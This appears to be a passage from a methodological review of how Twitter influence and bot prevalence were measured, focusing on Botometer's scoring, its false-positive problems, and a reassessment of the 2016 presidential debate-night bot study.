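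If Leo is a bot, the follower-list rule ranks a bot as the most influential retweeter in the cascade, while the other methods assign it almost no influence. All the methods use the same data on who posted and when.

### How much the choice matters in real data

The reconstruction method that DeVerna and colleagues developed combines recency and follower counts, as the 2018 formula does, but in a different way. It works out one probability from each candidate's share of the followers and another from how recently each candidate posted, and then takes a weighted average:

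$$p = \gamma\,p_{\text{followers}} + (1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{recency}}$$

The recency part is proportional to the time since the earlier post raised to the power −α. If γ is 0.5, an account with no followers that posted a moment ago can get nearly half the credit for a retweet. The 2018 formula would give it none, because it multiplies recency by follower count. Both versions seem reasonable, but if γ is 0.5 and α is 2, Leo's expected number of descendants rises from 0.03 to 0.57, more than sixteenfold. The order of the retweeters stays the same, so comparing rankings would not reveal the change.

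DeVerna and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections. They used nine combinations of γ and α, and generated 100 random reconstructions for each. This experiment produced the low correlations with the raw star-shaped records. For one combination of settings, they also compared the top 5% of accounts in the raw data with the top 5% after reconstruction. About 10% of the accounts that appeared on either list appeared on both, which means that only about 18% of the accounts on each list were also on the other. On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, the rankings changed less, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.61.

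DeVerna and colleagues also compared reconstruction methods, using a well-known collection of true and false rumours that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Its creators had already built a tree for each cascade from follower data. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt about 28,000 of these trees with their own method and checked how many links matched. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the overlap was consistently below 20%. Two random reconstructions with the same settings also had little in common. The choice of method also changed the general shape of the trees, and putting more weight on recency produced longer chains.

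A single reconstructed tree is poor evidence about who passed a tweet to whom. Rizoiu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by averaging over all possible trees, since an average can be stable even when the individual trees are very different. But the average still depends on the probability the formula assigns to each tree, so choosing between two plausible formulas can change the result a lot.

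DeVerna and colleagues didn't compare bots with humans, so their results don't show whether the 2.5 ratio is too high or too low. Comparing two large groups could be more reliable than ranking individuals, because some errors would cancel out. But they would cancel only if they were similar for both groups, which is doubtful if likely bots and likely humans differ in follower counts or in how quickly they retweet.

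### Human judgements of influence

In *Empirically measuring online social influence*, Ram and Rizoiu (2024) tried to create a standard for comparison from people's judgments of influence. They chose 500 Twitter accounts from a discussion of the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker saw the profiles of two of the accounts, along with a third user, and decided which of the two would influence that user more. In some versions, workers instead decided which account the third user would be more likely to retweet.

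Comparing every pair repeatedly would have cost more than $7,000. Ram and Rizoiu instead used a sorting algorithm to select informative pairs, and budgeted for 36,252 comparisons at about $145. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each account a strength. The larger the gap in strength between two accounts, the more likely a worker is to prefer the stronger one. The ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with follower count.

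In *Conductance and Influence-Capital*, Ram and Rizoiu used this human ranking to compare the 2018 estimate with PageRank on the follower network, the number of retweets received and a variant of PageRank. The 2018 estimate came closest to the human ranking, followed by PageRank. This is the best available evidence that the method produces sensible results for real accounts.

This evidence is still fairly limited. The workers judged who looked influential from a profile and a few tweets, and couldn't know who had caused anyone to retweet. The profiles displayed follower counts, and the system blocked workers whose answers disagreed too often with those counts in clear cases. The reported worker accuracy of 72% was also measured against follower count. A measure built on follower counts therefore had an advantage, and Ram and Rizoiu didn't compare it with follower count alone.

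Their newer model did better than the 2018 estimate at almost all settings, although they chose its settings using the same 500 accounts. The version they went on to use counts an indirect retweet, one step further along the chain, as a fiftieth of a direct one, whereas the 2018 method counts both in full. If the human ranking is a good guide, retweets far down a chain may need much less weight than they were given in the debate study.

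### Feeds ordered by algorithm

The 2018 formula and the follower-list rule are both based on the assumption that people see the newest tweets first. Zola and colleagues point out that Twitter no longer ordered tweets by time alone, but also took account of people's interests, past interactions and trending topics. A feed like this may put a six-hour-old tweet first because the reader often replies to its author. The 2018 formula would give that tweet less than a millionth of the weight of a new one from an account with the same number of followers.

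A ranked feed also makes follower count a worse guide to an account's audience, because it shows a tweet to only some of the author's followers and may show it to many people who don't follow the author. According to DeVerna and colleagues, half or more of the posts in X's "For You" feed now come from accounts the reader doesn't follow. Ram and Rizoiu's newer model partly allows for this by giving every earlier account some chance of being the source of a retweet, even if that account has no follow link to the retweeter.

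The harder problem is that a recommended tweet may have no single source among the earlier retweeters. Suppose that 100 bots retweet a post, and the feed's algorithm treats this as a sign of popularity and shows the post to 10,000 strangers. If 50 of them retweet it, the bots had an effect, but none of the 50 saw a bot's retweet. The 2018 method would divide the credit by follower count and age, and could give nearly all of it to a celebrity who retweeted the post early. It would produce the same result if the algorithm had promoted the post for some other reason.

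Better data would only partly resolve who influenced a share. DeVerna and colleagues discuss research at Facebook, where staff could see which posts people had clicked on. Someone may notice a post because a friend shared it, then open the original and share it from there. Even with a complete log of these clicks, researchers would have to decide whether the friend or the original author was the source.

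## How bot scores are made and how often they are wrong

Many political studies of Twitter relied on Botometer to tell bots from people. Researchers at Indiana University released it in May 2014 as BotOrNot. A Google Scholar search for the two names in May 2022 returned 1,720 results, according to Gallwitz and Kreil's *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*.

### From labelled accounts to a score

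BotOrNot is a supervised classifier, which means it learns from accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Davis, Varol and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans (*BotOrNot*, 2016). Another team had caught the bots in 2009 and 2010 with honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages in the expectation that only bots would follow them.

For each account, the program downloads up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it. It then calculates more than 1,000 features, or measurements, in six groups:

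- User features come from the profile, such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture.
- Friend features describe the accounts that it exchanges retweets and mentions with, such as how many followers they have.
- Network features describe the shape of the networks that these retweets and mentions form, and which hashtags appear together.
- Timing features include the gaps between tweets.
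- Content features include the length of tweets and how often they use each part of speech.
- Sentiment features measure emotional tone, partly through emoticons.

The total is so high because many of the measurements are distributions, and the program summarises each one with eight numbers. The gaps between an account's tweets, for example, produce a mean, a median, a minimum and five other numbers. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 features for the second version, which was current from May 2016 to May 2018, a period that includes the first presidential debate.

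A random forest turns the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies the account as "bot" or "human" after a series of yes/no questions (is the account less than 40 days old? does it tweet more than 50 times a day?). The trees differ because each is trained on a random selection of the data. The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees, so a score of 0.6 means that 60 trees classified the account as a bot.

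Davis and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for the first version, meaning that a randomly chosen bot would get a higher score than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. They warned that the tool would probably do worse on current accounts because its training data were old.

Varol and colleagues confirmed this with 3,000 accounts active in late 2015. They took 300 from each tenth of the score range and labelled them all by hand with the help of four volunteers. The model trained on the honeypot data had a ROC-AUC of only 0.85 on these accounts. Adding them to the training data brought it back to 0.94, but the newer bots still looked more human than the honeypot bots, with scores clustered around 0.6 rather than 0.9. Human scores clustered around 0.1.

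The hand-made labels were uncertain too. The annotators had examples but no fixed rules, and spent about 35 seconds on each account. When two of them labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The classifier agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. When labels are this uncertain, a classifier's measured accuracy partly reflects how well it has learned the annotators' habits.

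### Why a score is not a probability

A bot score is the share of trees that vote "bot". An account with a score of 0.3 resembles the training bots less than an account with 0.4 does, but the share of accounts with a given score that are bots needn't match the score. Many users took a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot, or that software handled 30% of its activity. Both readings are wrong, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*.

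The third version of the tool, released in May 2018, fixed part of the problem by calibrating the scores. The developers fitted a curve to the training accounts so that about 70% of those with a calibrated score of 0.7 were bots. This did not change how the accounts ranked. The developers said that bots made up about half of the training data, though the totals in their paper give 65%. Bots are much rarer on Twitter, so a calibrated score of 0.7 still overstates the chance that an account found there is a bot.

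The third version also introduced the "complete automation probability", or CAP, which takes the rarity of bots into account. It uses Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid\text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})}{P(S\mid\text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})+P(S\mid\text{human})\,(1-P(\text{bot}))}$$

Here, S is the score and P(bot) is the prior, the share of bots among all accounts, which Botometer sets at 0.15. Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among humans. In an even mix of bots and humans, 80% of the accounts with that score would be bots. With a prior of 0.15, the CAP is (4 × 0.15) / (4 × 0.15 + 0.85), or 41%. If only 5% of the accounts in a discussion were bots, the correct probability would be 17%.

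The CAP is a better guide to a single account than the score, but it depends on the prior, the assumed share of accounts that are bots. Botometer used a prior of 0.15 for every account, though Yang and colleagues note that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher one. The 0.15 is the top of a range from Varol and colleagues, who ran their classifier on 14 million active, English-language accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. Rodič repeats the range in 2025 as an estimate for social media accounts in general.

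In their own test, the classifier disagreed with the annotators on 14% of accounts, after weighting the results to match the 14 million. That error rate is about as large as the estimated share of bots, 15%, but the estimate could still be right because humans mistaken for bots and bots mistaken for humans partly cancel out. But Gallwitz and Kreil point out that nobody checked by hand the accounts counted in the 15%.

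### Choosing a threshold

Thresholds vary a lot between studies. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) lists 0.43 in a Pew Research Center study of links on Twitter, 0.76 in Keller and Klinger's study of the 2017 German election, and a CAP of 0.25 in a study of reactions to mass shootings. *Insights into elections* (Schuchard and Crooks, 2021) reports that many studies have used 0.5, but it uses 0.8. The debate-night study used 0.6 for its bot group.

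These numbers aren't directly comparable. With a prior of 0.15, a CAP of 0.25 corresponds to about 0.65 on a scale calibrated to an even mix of bots and humans. It is therefore a stricter threshold than it sounds, although three out of four accounts with exactly that value should be human. Because the scores were recalibrated in 2018, 0.6 in the second version and 0.6 in the third are also different thresholds.

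Botometer's developers gave mixed advice about thresholds. The FAQ on their website discouraged users from setting an arbitrary threshold and treating every account that scores above it as a bot, but Yang and colleagues call thresholds useful for scientists who want to count the bots in a collection.

Gallwitz and Kreil object that the threshold largely determines the count. In 2019 they scored 521,991 followers of German political parties. Of these, 52% counted as bots at a threshold of 0.76 and 67% at a threshold of 0.5. They argue that picking the right threshold requires knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

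This is a strong argument against counting unchecked scores. Gallwitz and Kreil also conclude that such tools offer little hope of estimating how common bots are, which seems too pessimistic. Researchers could label random samples of the accounts above and below the threshold and correct the count for the errors they find. The threshold would then mainly affect how much labelling they had to do. The corrected count would still depend on how well people can recognise bots.

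### Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer on five sets of accounts. Four sets contained accounts that were obviously human or obviously bots. These were 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots that mostly came from Botwiki (an online collection of creative bots) and 27 German-language bots. The fifth set contained 2,161 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, which brought the total to 4,134. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested scores for every account each day from March 3 to June 2, 2019, and obtained 374,724 valid scores.

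The ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of bots a classifier catches against the share of humans it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.85 for the whole collection, using each account's average score over the three months. The figure was 0.93 for the US politicians and the Botwiki-type bots, and 0.76 for the German politicians and the German bots. When they paired the German politicians with the Botwiki-type bots instead, it rose only to 0.77, so most of the gap came from how Botometer scored the politicians.

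The American result may understate how often Botometer mistakes humans for bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil tested members of Congress in April 2018, Botometer rated 47% of them as bots at a threshold of 0.5. By May 2019, the share had fallen to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Botometer's third version came out between the two tests, and its training data did include 5,970 celebrity accounts that the second version lacked. The 47% figure is more relevant to studies of 2016 because the second version was still current at the first test.

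The rarity of bots affects precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, but not the ROC-AUC. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore also plotted precision against recall, the share of all bots that the classifier catches. The area under this curve, the PR-AUC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC equal to the share of bots in the sample.

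In the whole collection, 40% of the accounts were bots and the PR-AUC was 0.77. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then drew 100,000 accounts from it at random, allowing repeats, so that 15% were bots. The ROC-AUC was still 0.85, but the PR-AUC fell to 0.50. The PR-AUC also fell from 0.96 to 0.79 for the US politicians and bots, and from 0.81 to 0.30 for the German politicians and the same bots.

Two of the published thresholds would have produced many errors in these samples. In the whole collection, a score threshold of 0.76 gave a precision of 59% and a recall of 20%, and a CAP threshold of 0.25 gave 55% and 29%. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, the 0.76 threshold gave a precision of 24% and a recall of 10%, so about three-quarters of the accounts labeled as bots belonged to members of parliament, and the tool missed nine out of ten real bots.

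Scores also changed from day to day. Of the bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected from Botwiki and elsewhere, 27% were above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others. The same was true of 14% of the bots from the older labelled set, 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US ones. These figures include any account that crossed the threshold even once in three months, so two studies done a week apart would differ by less, though they would still label slightly different sets of accounts as bots.

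Botometer's developers responded that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with a score above 0.76 and found only one who had done so, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected Botometer to do well on such clear-cut accounts and worse on ordinary ones, but it would not necessarily do worse on ordinary ones. A person can easily recognise a bot that posts generated art and describes itself as a bot, but that bot may have little in common with the spam accounts used to train the classifier. National politicians are also unusual Twitter users. The test shows that precision can be poor, but researchers studying another group of accounts would have to measure precision for that group.

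### How rarity turns small error rates into large ones

The sample of 100,000 accounts contained 15,000 bots and 85,000 humans. At a threshold of 0.76, Botometer correctly flagged about 3,000 of the bots. These made up 59% of the accounts it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 2,100 humans. That is only 2.5% of the humans in the sample, but about two in five of the flagged accounts.

The table applies the same error rates to populations with different shares of bots. It also includes the rates that Varol and colleagues measured for the second version at a more lenient threshold, which caught 89% of the bots and flagged 15% of the humans.

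| Bots among all accounts | Precision, strict threshold (catches 20% of bots, flags 2.5% of humans) | Precision, lenient threshold (catches 89% of bots, flags 15% of humans) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 80% |
| 15% | 59% | 51% |
| 5% | 30% | 24% |
| 1% | 8% | 6% |

The share of flagged accounts that are actually bots depends much more on how common bots are than on which threshold the study uses. The strict threshold misses most of the bots and improves precision by a fairly small amount. If bots make up 1% of the accounts in a discussion, more than nine in ten flagged accounts are human under either threshold.

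A classifier that flags 15% of humans as bots would label 15% of accounts as bots in a discussion that had none. The share of humans wrongly flagged was probably lower than 15% among typical accounts, because Varol and colleagues chose to label as many high-scoring accounts as low-scoring ones. Error rates also vary between groups of users, so the table is only a rough guide to any real study.

### What people found when they looked at the flagged accounts

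Gallwitz and Kreil looked up accounts that Botometer had flagged and tried to find out who ran them, starting with followers of German political parties. Keller and Klinger had concluded that 9.9% of the parties' followers during the 2017 campaign were social bots, but couldn't give Gallwitz and Kreil a single credible example. Gallwitz and Kreil applied Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76 to their own 2019 scores, sorted the 270,572 accounts above it and inspected every 2,500th one, 109 in all.

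Gallwitz and Kreil judged that none of the 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account got close to the maximum bot score after its first tweet. Long inactivity also seemed to raise scores. One of the accounts belonged to a local branch of the Christian Democrats that often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter. Six of the accounts had posted from inside mobile games.

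Gallwitz and Kreil found no social bots in a sample of 109 flagged accounts, so their best guess for the number following the parties is zero. But the result is also compatible with as many as 3% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000 accounts. The sample also may not represent the accounts that Keller and Klinger counted. Gallwitz and Kreil flagged five times as large a share of the followers, perhaps because of the recalibration in 2018. And it's hard to know who runs an account that has tweeted once. Some of these idle accounts could have been fake followers, since Yang and colleagues mention that a few dollars can buy thousands of them.

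The second check is more relevant to studies of retweets because every account in it had posted about the topic being studied. Dunn and colleagues had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and, using a threshold of 0.5, counted 197,971 of them as bots. They were the only researchers Gallwitz and Kreil had asked who shared their list. Gallwitz and Kreil selected every 1,500th account on it and were able to inspect 121 of those.

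Of these, 116 showed no signs of automation. They included a pediatrician in California, a former director at the World Health Organization and the World Association for Medical Law. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of research jobs in the Netherlands, but none used it to spread criticism of vaccines. The precision was therefore about 4%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures were much higher, but their samples contained 15% bots by design. The results are consistent if bots were rare among accounts that tweeted about vaccines.

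Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies by other teams. One team labelled 500 accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other looked at 68 flagged accounts in a vaccine discussion and found that one was automated.

Botometer can also mistake bots for humans. In tests in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that it rated 36% of the known bots on a *New Scientist* list and 61% of the bots from Botwiki as human.

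These checks are convincing where the inspectors could match an account to a named person with a job and a photograph, but less so for anonymous accounts. Yang and colleagues cite research in which neither people nor supervised classifiers could identify coordinated spambots that looked genuine when viewed individually. The evidence is therefore strong that many supposed bots were people, but weaker for Gallwitz and Kreil's broader claim that nobody has produced a credible example of a malicious social bot.

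### What the classifiers learned

Some of the errors probably come from the training data. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the public collections of labelled accounts that most bot detectors rely on. They trained very small decision trees, which label an account after at most four questions, and compared them with the best published classifiers. On most of the collections, the small trees' accuracy was within five percentage points of the best classifiers' accuracy.

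In one popular collection, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" distinguished bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The humans in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program replied to people who had tweeted the word. In another collection, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account was 82% accurate. A complex classifier could get an excellent result on either collection without learning anything about automation.

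The honeypot accounts first used to train BotOrNot had a similar problem. Hays and colleagues classified that collection with 91% accuracy using a two-level decision tree in which account creation date was an important feature. The team that ran the honeypots collected spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and few of those accounts were more than a month old when collection began. Account age is one of BotOrNot's features, so part of its ROC-AUC of 0.95 may reflect when the spammers signed up. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the original study called these accounts "content polluters" and didn't claim that they were automated.

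Hays and colleagues then trained classifiers on all but one of the collections and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a classifier labels correctly. Guessing would give 50%. In seven of ten tests, balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62%. In the other three it was between 77% and 84%, but those test collections shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

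This test used classifiers other than Botometer, with only four numbers per account (followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists). Hays and colleagues got similar results when they used more of the available data in tests with pairs of collections. Yang and colleagues had run a comparable experiment with all of Botometer's features and also found lower accuracy on unfamiliar collections. However, the tool did better with humans than with bots, and it could learn new kinds of bots without getting worse at recognising the old ones.

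The developers designed the fourth version, released in 2020, to address this problem. It has separate classifiers for several types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, and combines their results. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that it performed better than the version they had tested, but say that it still had too little training data in other languages and that its scores might still be unstable. Hays and colleagues doubt that the types are representative. They found that they could use simple rules to identify which collection a bot came from, even among bots of the same type.

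Different detectors also flag different accounts. Schuchard and Crooks ran Botometer, Bot-hunter (a classifier from Carnegie Mellon University) and DeBot, which looks for accounts that tweet at nearly the same times, on 43.5 million tweets from 3.2 million accounts in the month before the 2018 US midterm elections. The detectors flagged 254,492 different accounts in total, but only eight were flagged by all three.

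Schuchard and Crooks conclude that each detector finds its own kind of bot and that researchers should combine them. That may be partly true, especially of DeBot, which looks for something different. But the detectors would also flag different accounts if they made different mistakes, and combining them would then add their false positives together. Botometer and Bot-hunter had about 16,600 flagged accounts in common, roughly three times as many as would be expected by chance, so their results were related. Botometer and DeBot had fewer than 400 in common, about half the number expected by chance. Some of that shortfall may be due to accounts that disappeared before Botometer could score them.

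The developers' advice has moved closer to that of their critics. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide from the Botometer team, recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the discussion under study and training a classifier on them. It suggests that researchers who can't do this use an existing tool such as Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also consider Botometer useful as one step in an investigation if researchers check a sample by hand, repeat the scoring over time and publish the identities of the accounts they call bots. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes the developers' view that researchers have validated the tool extensively in the field, but the supporting passage mostly cites studies that applied the tool rather than studies that tested whether its labels were right.

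### News organisations and suspended accounts

Organisations' accounts often get high bot scores, which Varol and colleagues attribute to the mix of people and automatic tools that may run them. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer rated 17.7% of Reuters journalists, 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 21.9% of UN Women staff as bots. Other detectors can have the same problem. In Beskow and Carley (2020), *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, CNN's main account has a bot score of 0.43, while the accounts of Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the World Health Organization score 0.03 or less.

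Some of these cases may not be errors. A news account that automatically posts every new headline is a bot in the ordinary sense because it is largely automated, but it is not a fake person. Hays and colleagues point out that neither label may suit an institution's account. Still, a newsroom in the bot group is a serious problem for a study of political manipulation, because news organisations often have huge followings. A few large newsrooms could raise a ratio like the debate-night study's, whereas ordinary people in the bot group would tend to bring it closer to 1.

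Accounts that Twitter has suspended cause the opposite problem. Botometer can't score them because it needs to download an account's recent tweets, and they are the accounts most likely to have broken Twitter's rules on automation. Beskow and Carley sampled a million accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19 between mid-March and the end of April 2020. When they checked again, 70,842 were missing, and Twitter had suspended 9,639 of those. A study that scores accounts months or years later would lose more. Suspension isn't proof of automation, since Twitter also suspends people for abuse.

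Birdspotter's classifier avoids this by using only tweets that researchers have already saved. It uses profile data, the wording of tweets and descriptions, and hashtags, and it can score accounts that Twitter has since removed. Ram and colleagues trained it on four public collections, which included verified accounts and self-declared bots. They report that it separated bots from humans better than Botometer did. But telling a verified account from a self-declared bot is fairly easy, and birdspotter had been trained on the same collections, so this advantage may not carry over to ordinary political accounts.

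Ram and colleagues found three people to whom birdspotter had given bot scores of 0.83 to 0.93. After they labelled the three as human and retrained the classifier, the scores fell to between 0.30 and 0.56. One of the three would still count as a bot at a threshold of 0.5.

### Data access since 2023 and accounts written by language models

Botometer depended on free or cheap access to Twitter's data, which the company ended in 2023. The tool could no longer score accounts on request, and its website switched to an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. Better access to current posts would help studies of recent elections, but it wouldn't recover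 the profiles and timelines used to calculate a score from 2016.

Text written by language models can get past detectors that rely on content. Varol and colleagues found that Botometer's other feature groups also worked fairly well alone on the bots of the time, with a ROC-AUC above 0.9 for profile data and above 0.8 for the rest. A detector could still catch a bot that writes like a person but posts at strange hours or has an odd set of contacts. But Yang and colleagues noted in 2019 that sophisticated bots could already imitate human posting times.

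The collections that Hays and colleagues examined date from 2020 or earlier, before people could easily use chatbots to run accounts, so a detector's accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well it recognises such accounts now. New collections would need reliable labels, and annotators may no longer be able to provide them by reading a few tweets. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to judge an account to be a bot when they disagree with its opinions, which is a particular problem for labels in political research.

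## The 2016 debate-night study

Rizoiu and colleagues studied a large collection of tweets from the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, on 26 September 2016. They estimated the influence of every account in the collection, looked up the accounts' bot scores, and compared accounts with high scores to accounts with low ones. They also sorted some of the accounts by party.

### Two hours of tweets

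The dataset covers 8:45 to 10:45 pm Eastern time, which includes the 90-minute debate and the 15 minutes before and after it. The tweets came from Twitter's "firehose", the full stream of public tweets, so the collection should be complete. Each tweet had to contain at least one of eight hashtags, some neutral, such as #DebateNight and #election2016, and others naming a candidate, such as #Hillary2016 and #Trump2016. The dataset contains 6,498,818 tweets and retweets from 1,451,388 accounts, including 200,191 cascades of three or more tweets.

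The two-hour window cuts cascades short. A tweet from 8:50 had nearly two hours to collect retweets, while one from 10:40 had five minutes. An account that posted mostly at the start of the evening would therefore look more influential than one that posted the same things at the end. The collection also leaves out anyone who wrote about the debate without using one of the hashtags. It's hard to say whether either limitation favoured likely bots or likely humans.

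To work out which side an account was on, the researchers went through the 1,000 most common hashtags in the collection and judged which ones favoured a party. Where the meaning was unclear, they read some of the tweets and looked at the profiles of the people who posted them. They found, for example, that #partyoflincoln was mainly pro-Trump. They identified 93 pro-Democrat hashtags and 86 pro-Republican ones. An attack on one candidate counts as support for the other, so a conservative who tweeted #nevertrump counts as pro-Democrat.

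Each account that used these hashtags got a polarization score:

$$P = \frac{R - D}{R + D}$$

R is the number of pro-Republican hashtags that the account used, and D is the number of pro-Democrat ones. Their sum, R + D, is the account's "political engagement". The study counts an account as Republican if P is at least 0.4 and as Democrat if P is −0.4 or lower. An account that used seven Republican hashtags and three Democratic ones would have a P of exactly 0.4.

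Only 46,906 accounts, or 3.2%, used any of the 179 partisan hashtags, and they did so in 65,031 tweets. That is an average of 1.4 tweets per account, so the labels of at least six in ten of these accounts depend on a single tweet. All of the study's findings about parties come from this 3.2% of accounts.

### Four groups of accounts

The researchers requested bot scores from BotOrNot in July 2017, about ten months after the debate. BotOrNot uses an account's latest 200 tweets, so the score of an account that tweeted 50 times a day reflected only four days in the summer of 2017. An account that someone ran by hand in 2016 and automated the following spring could have been classified as a likely bot.

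BotOrNot couldn't score suspended accounts or "protected" accounts, whose tweets only approved followers can see, so the researchers put each kind in its own group. They treated protected accounts as ordinary users because they assumed no organisation or broadcasting bot would hide its tweets. They thought many of the suspended accounts were probably bots.

| Group | Criterion | Accounts | Share of all accounts | Partisan accounts | Republican share of partisan accounts |
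|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely humans | Score of 0.2 or less | 499,822 | 34.4% | 11,972 | 55.1% |
| Likely bots | Score of 0.6 or more | 17,561 | 1.2% | 435 | 57.5% |
| Suspended | Suspended by July 2017 | 10,162 | 0.7% | 265 | 58.1% |
| Protected | Tweets hidden from the public | 45,316 | 3.1% | 1,245 | 53.0% |
| None of these | Everyone else | 878,527 | 60.5% | 30,382 | 49.2% |

The last row doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its totals. About 878,500 accounts, or 61%, are in none of the four groups. Most of them presumably had scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and some no longer existed. Leaving out ambiguous accounts is a reasonable way to get two cleaner groups, but it makes the study's "average human" an average over only the third of accounts that looked most human.

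A press release from ANU, the Australian university that led the study, gave a higher figure for bots. It quoted Timothy Graham, one of the researchers, as saying that "only 4.8 per cent of the users were clearly bots". The likely bots in the table are 1.2% of the users. Adding the suspended accounts to the likely bots and dividing by the total of the four groups gives 4.8%, which is probably how the figure was calculated. If so, it counts every suspended account as a bot and leaves out the 61% of accounts in no group.

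### What the researchers found

The average likely bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average likely human (p = 0.0025). If there were no real difference between the groups, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 0.25% of the time. Suspended accounts were also more influential than likely humans and protected accounts.

The ratio compares average cascade influence, which includes estimated credit for passing on other people's tweets. Some coverage confused this influence with retweet rate. Luntz (2018), for example, wrote in *Twitter Bots Had More Influence Than Humans During The 2016 Election* that bots averaged 2.5 times the retweet rate of humans.

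Likely bots also posted more of their own tweets and retweeted more, although they "favorited" (liked) fewer tweets. They had higher political engagement (p = 0.00009). Greater activity doesn't directly raise an account's influence score, because the score is an average.

The average pro-Republican likely bot was twice as influential as the average pro-Democrat one (p = 0.0096). Among all partisan accounts, however, those in the top fifth by influence were more likely to be pro-Democrat, which Rizoiu and colleagues attribute to the many public figures who supported Clinton. Accounts between the 40th and 80th percentiles were more likely to be pro-Republican.

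The researchers combined these results in what they call a polarization map. Each partisan account's influence percentile sets its horizontal position on the map, and its bot score sets its vertical position. The researchers estimated the density of each party's accounts across the map, then coloured each point by the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Red means Republicans are denser there, blue means Democrats are, and white means the two are about equal. Because most bot scores fall in a narrow range, the researchers stretched the vertical axis so that bands of equal height contain equal numbers of accounts.

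The map is blue at high influence across most of the range of bot scores. The largest red area is at middling influence and low bot scores, so most of Trump's supporters in the data appear to have been ordinary people with moderate influence. The top right corner, where both influence and bot scores are high, is also red, which is the basis for the paper's statement that "highly influential bots are mostly pro-Republican".

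That corner contains few accounts. The colours show proportions, so an area with three Republicans and one Democrat looks the same as one with 3,000 and 1,000. Only 435 partisan accounts had scores of 0.6 or more, and perhaps only a hundred or so of those were also highly influential. The red area at low bot scores is much better supported, since almost 12,000 partisan accounts were likely human.

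### How many of the likely bots were bots

Even a small error rate in the classifier could mean that most of the likely bots were human. BotOrNot could score about 1.4 million of the accounts, most of which surely belonged to people, and it flagged 17,561 as likely bots by giving them a score of 0.6 or more. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, it would flag about 14,000 humans, who would make up about four in five of the likely bots.

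Wrongly flagging 1% of humans is a low error rate for this kind of tool. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of a later version, even a strict threshold flagged about 2.5% of humans as bots. The error rate in the debate data can't have been that high, because only 1.3% of the accounts with scores were flagged. But for at least half of the flagged accounts to be bots, the error rate would have to be about 0.6% or lower.

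Rizoiu and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 100 accounts with scores above 0.5 and found that "several" were human. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced the errors by 3%, though they say they chose 0.6 because they were looking for account automation in a broad sense. If "several" means fewer than ten, more than 90% of the accounts in the sample were bots. That would be a far higher share than Gallwitz and Kreil found in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, where about 4% of the flagged accounts they checked in a vaccine discussion showed automation. It would also be better than the accuracy reported by the classifier's own developers, Varol and colleagues, which fluctuated between 60% and 80% for scores from 0.4 to 0.8.

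The debate paper doesn't give the number of errors or explain how the researchers recognised a bot, so its check is hard to compare with the others. Part of the gap may come from how a bot is defined. The paper acknowledges that organisations often get high scores but says this isn't a concern, because the aim is to detect "highly automated" accounts. Someone who counts an automatic news feed as a correct result will find fewer errors than someone looking for fake people.

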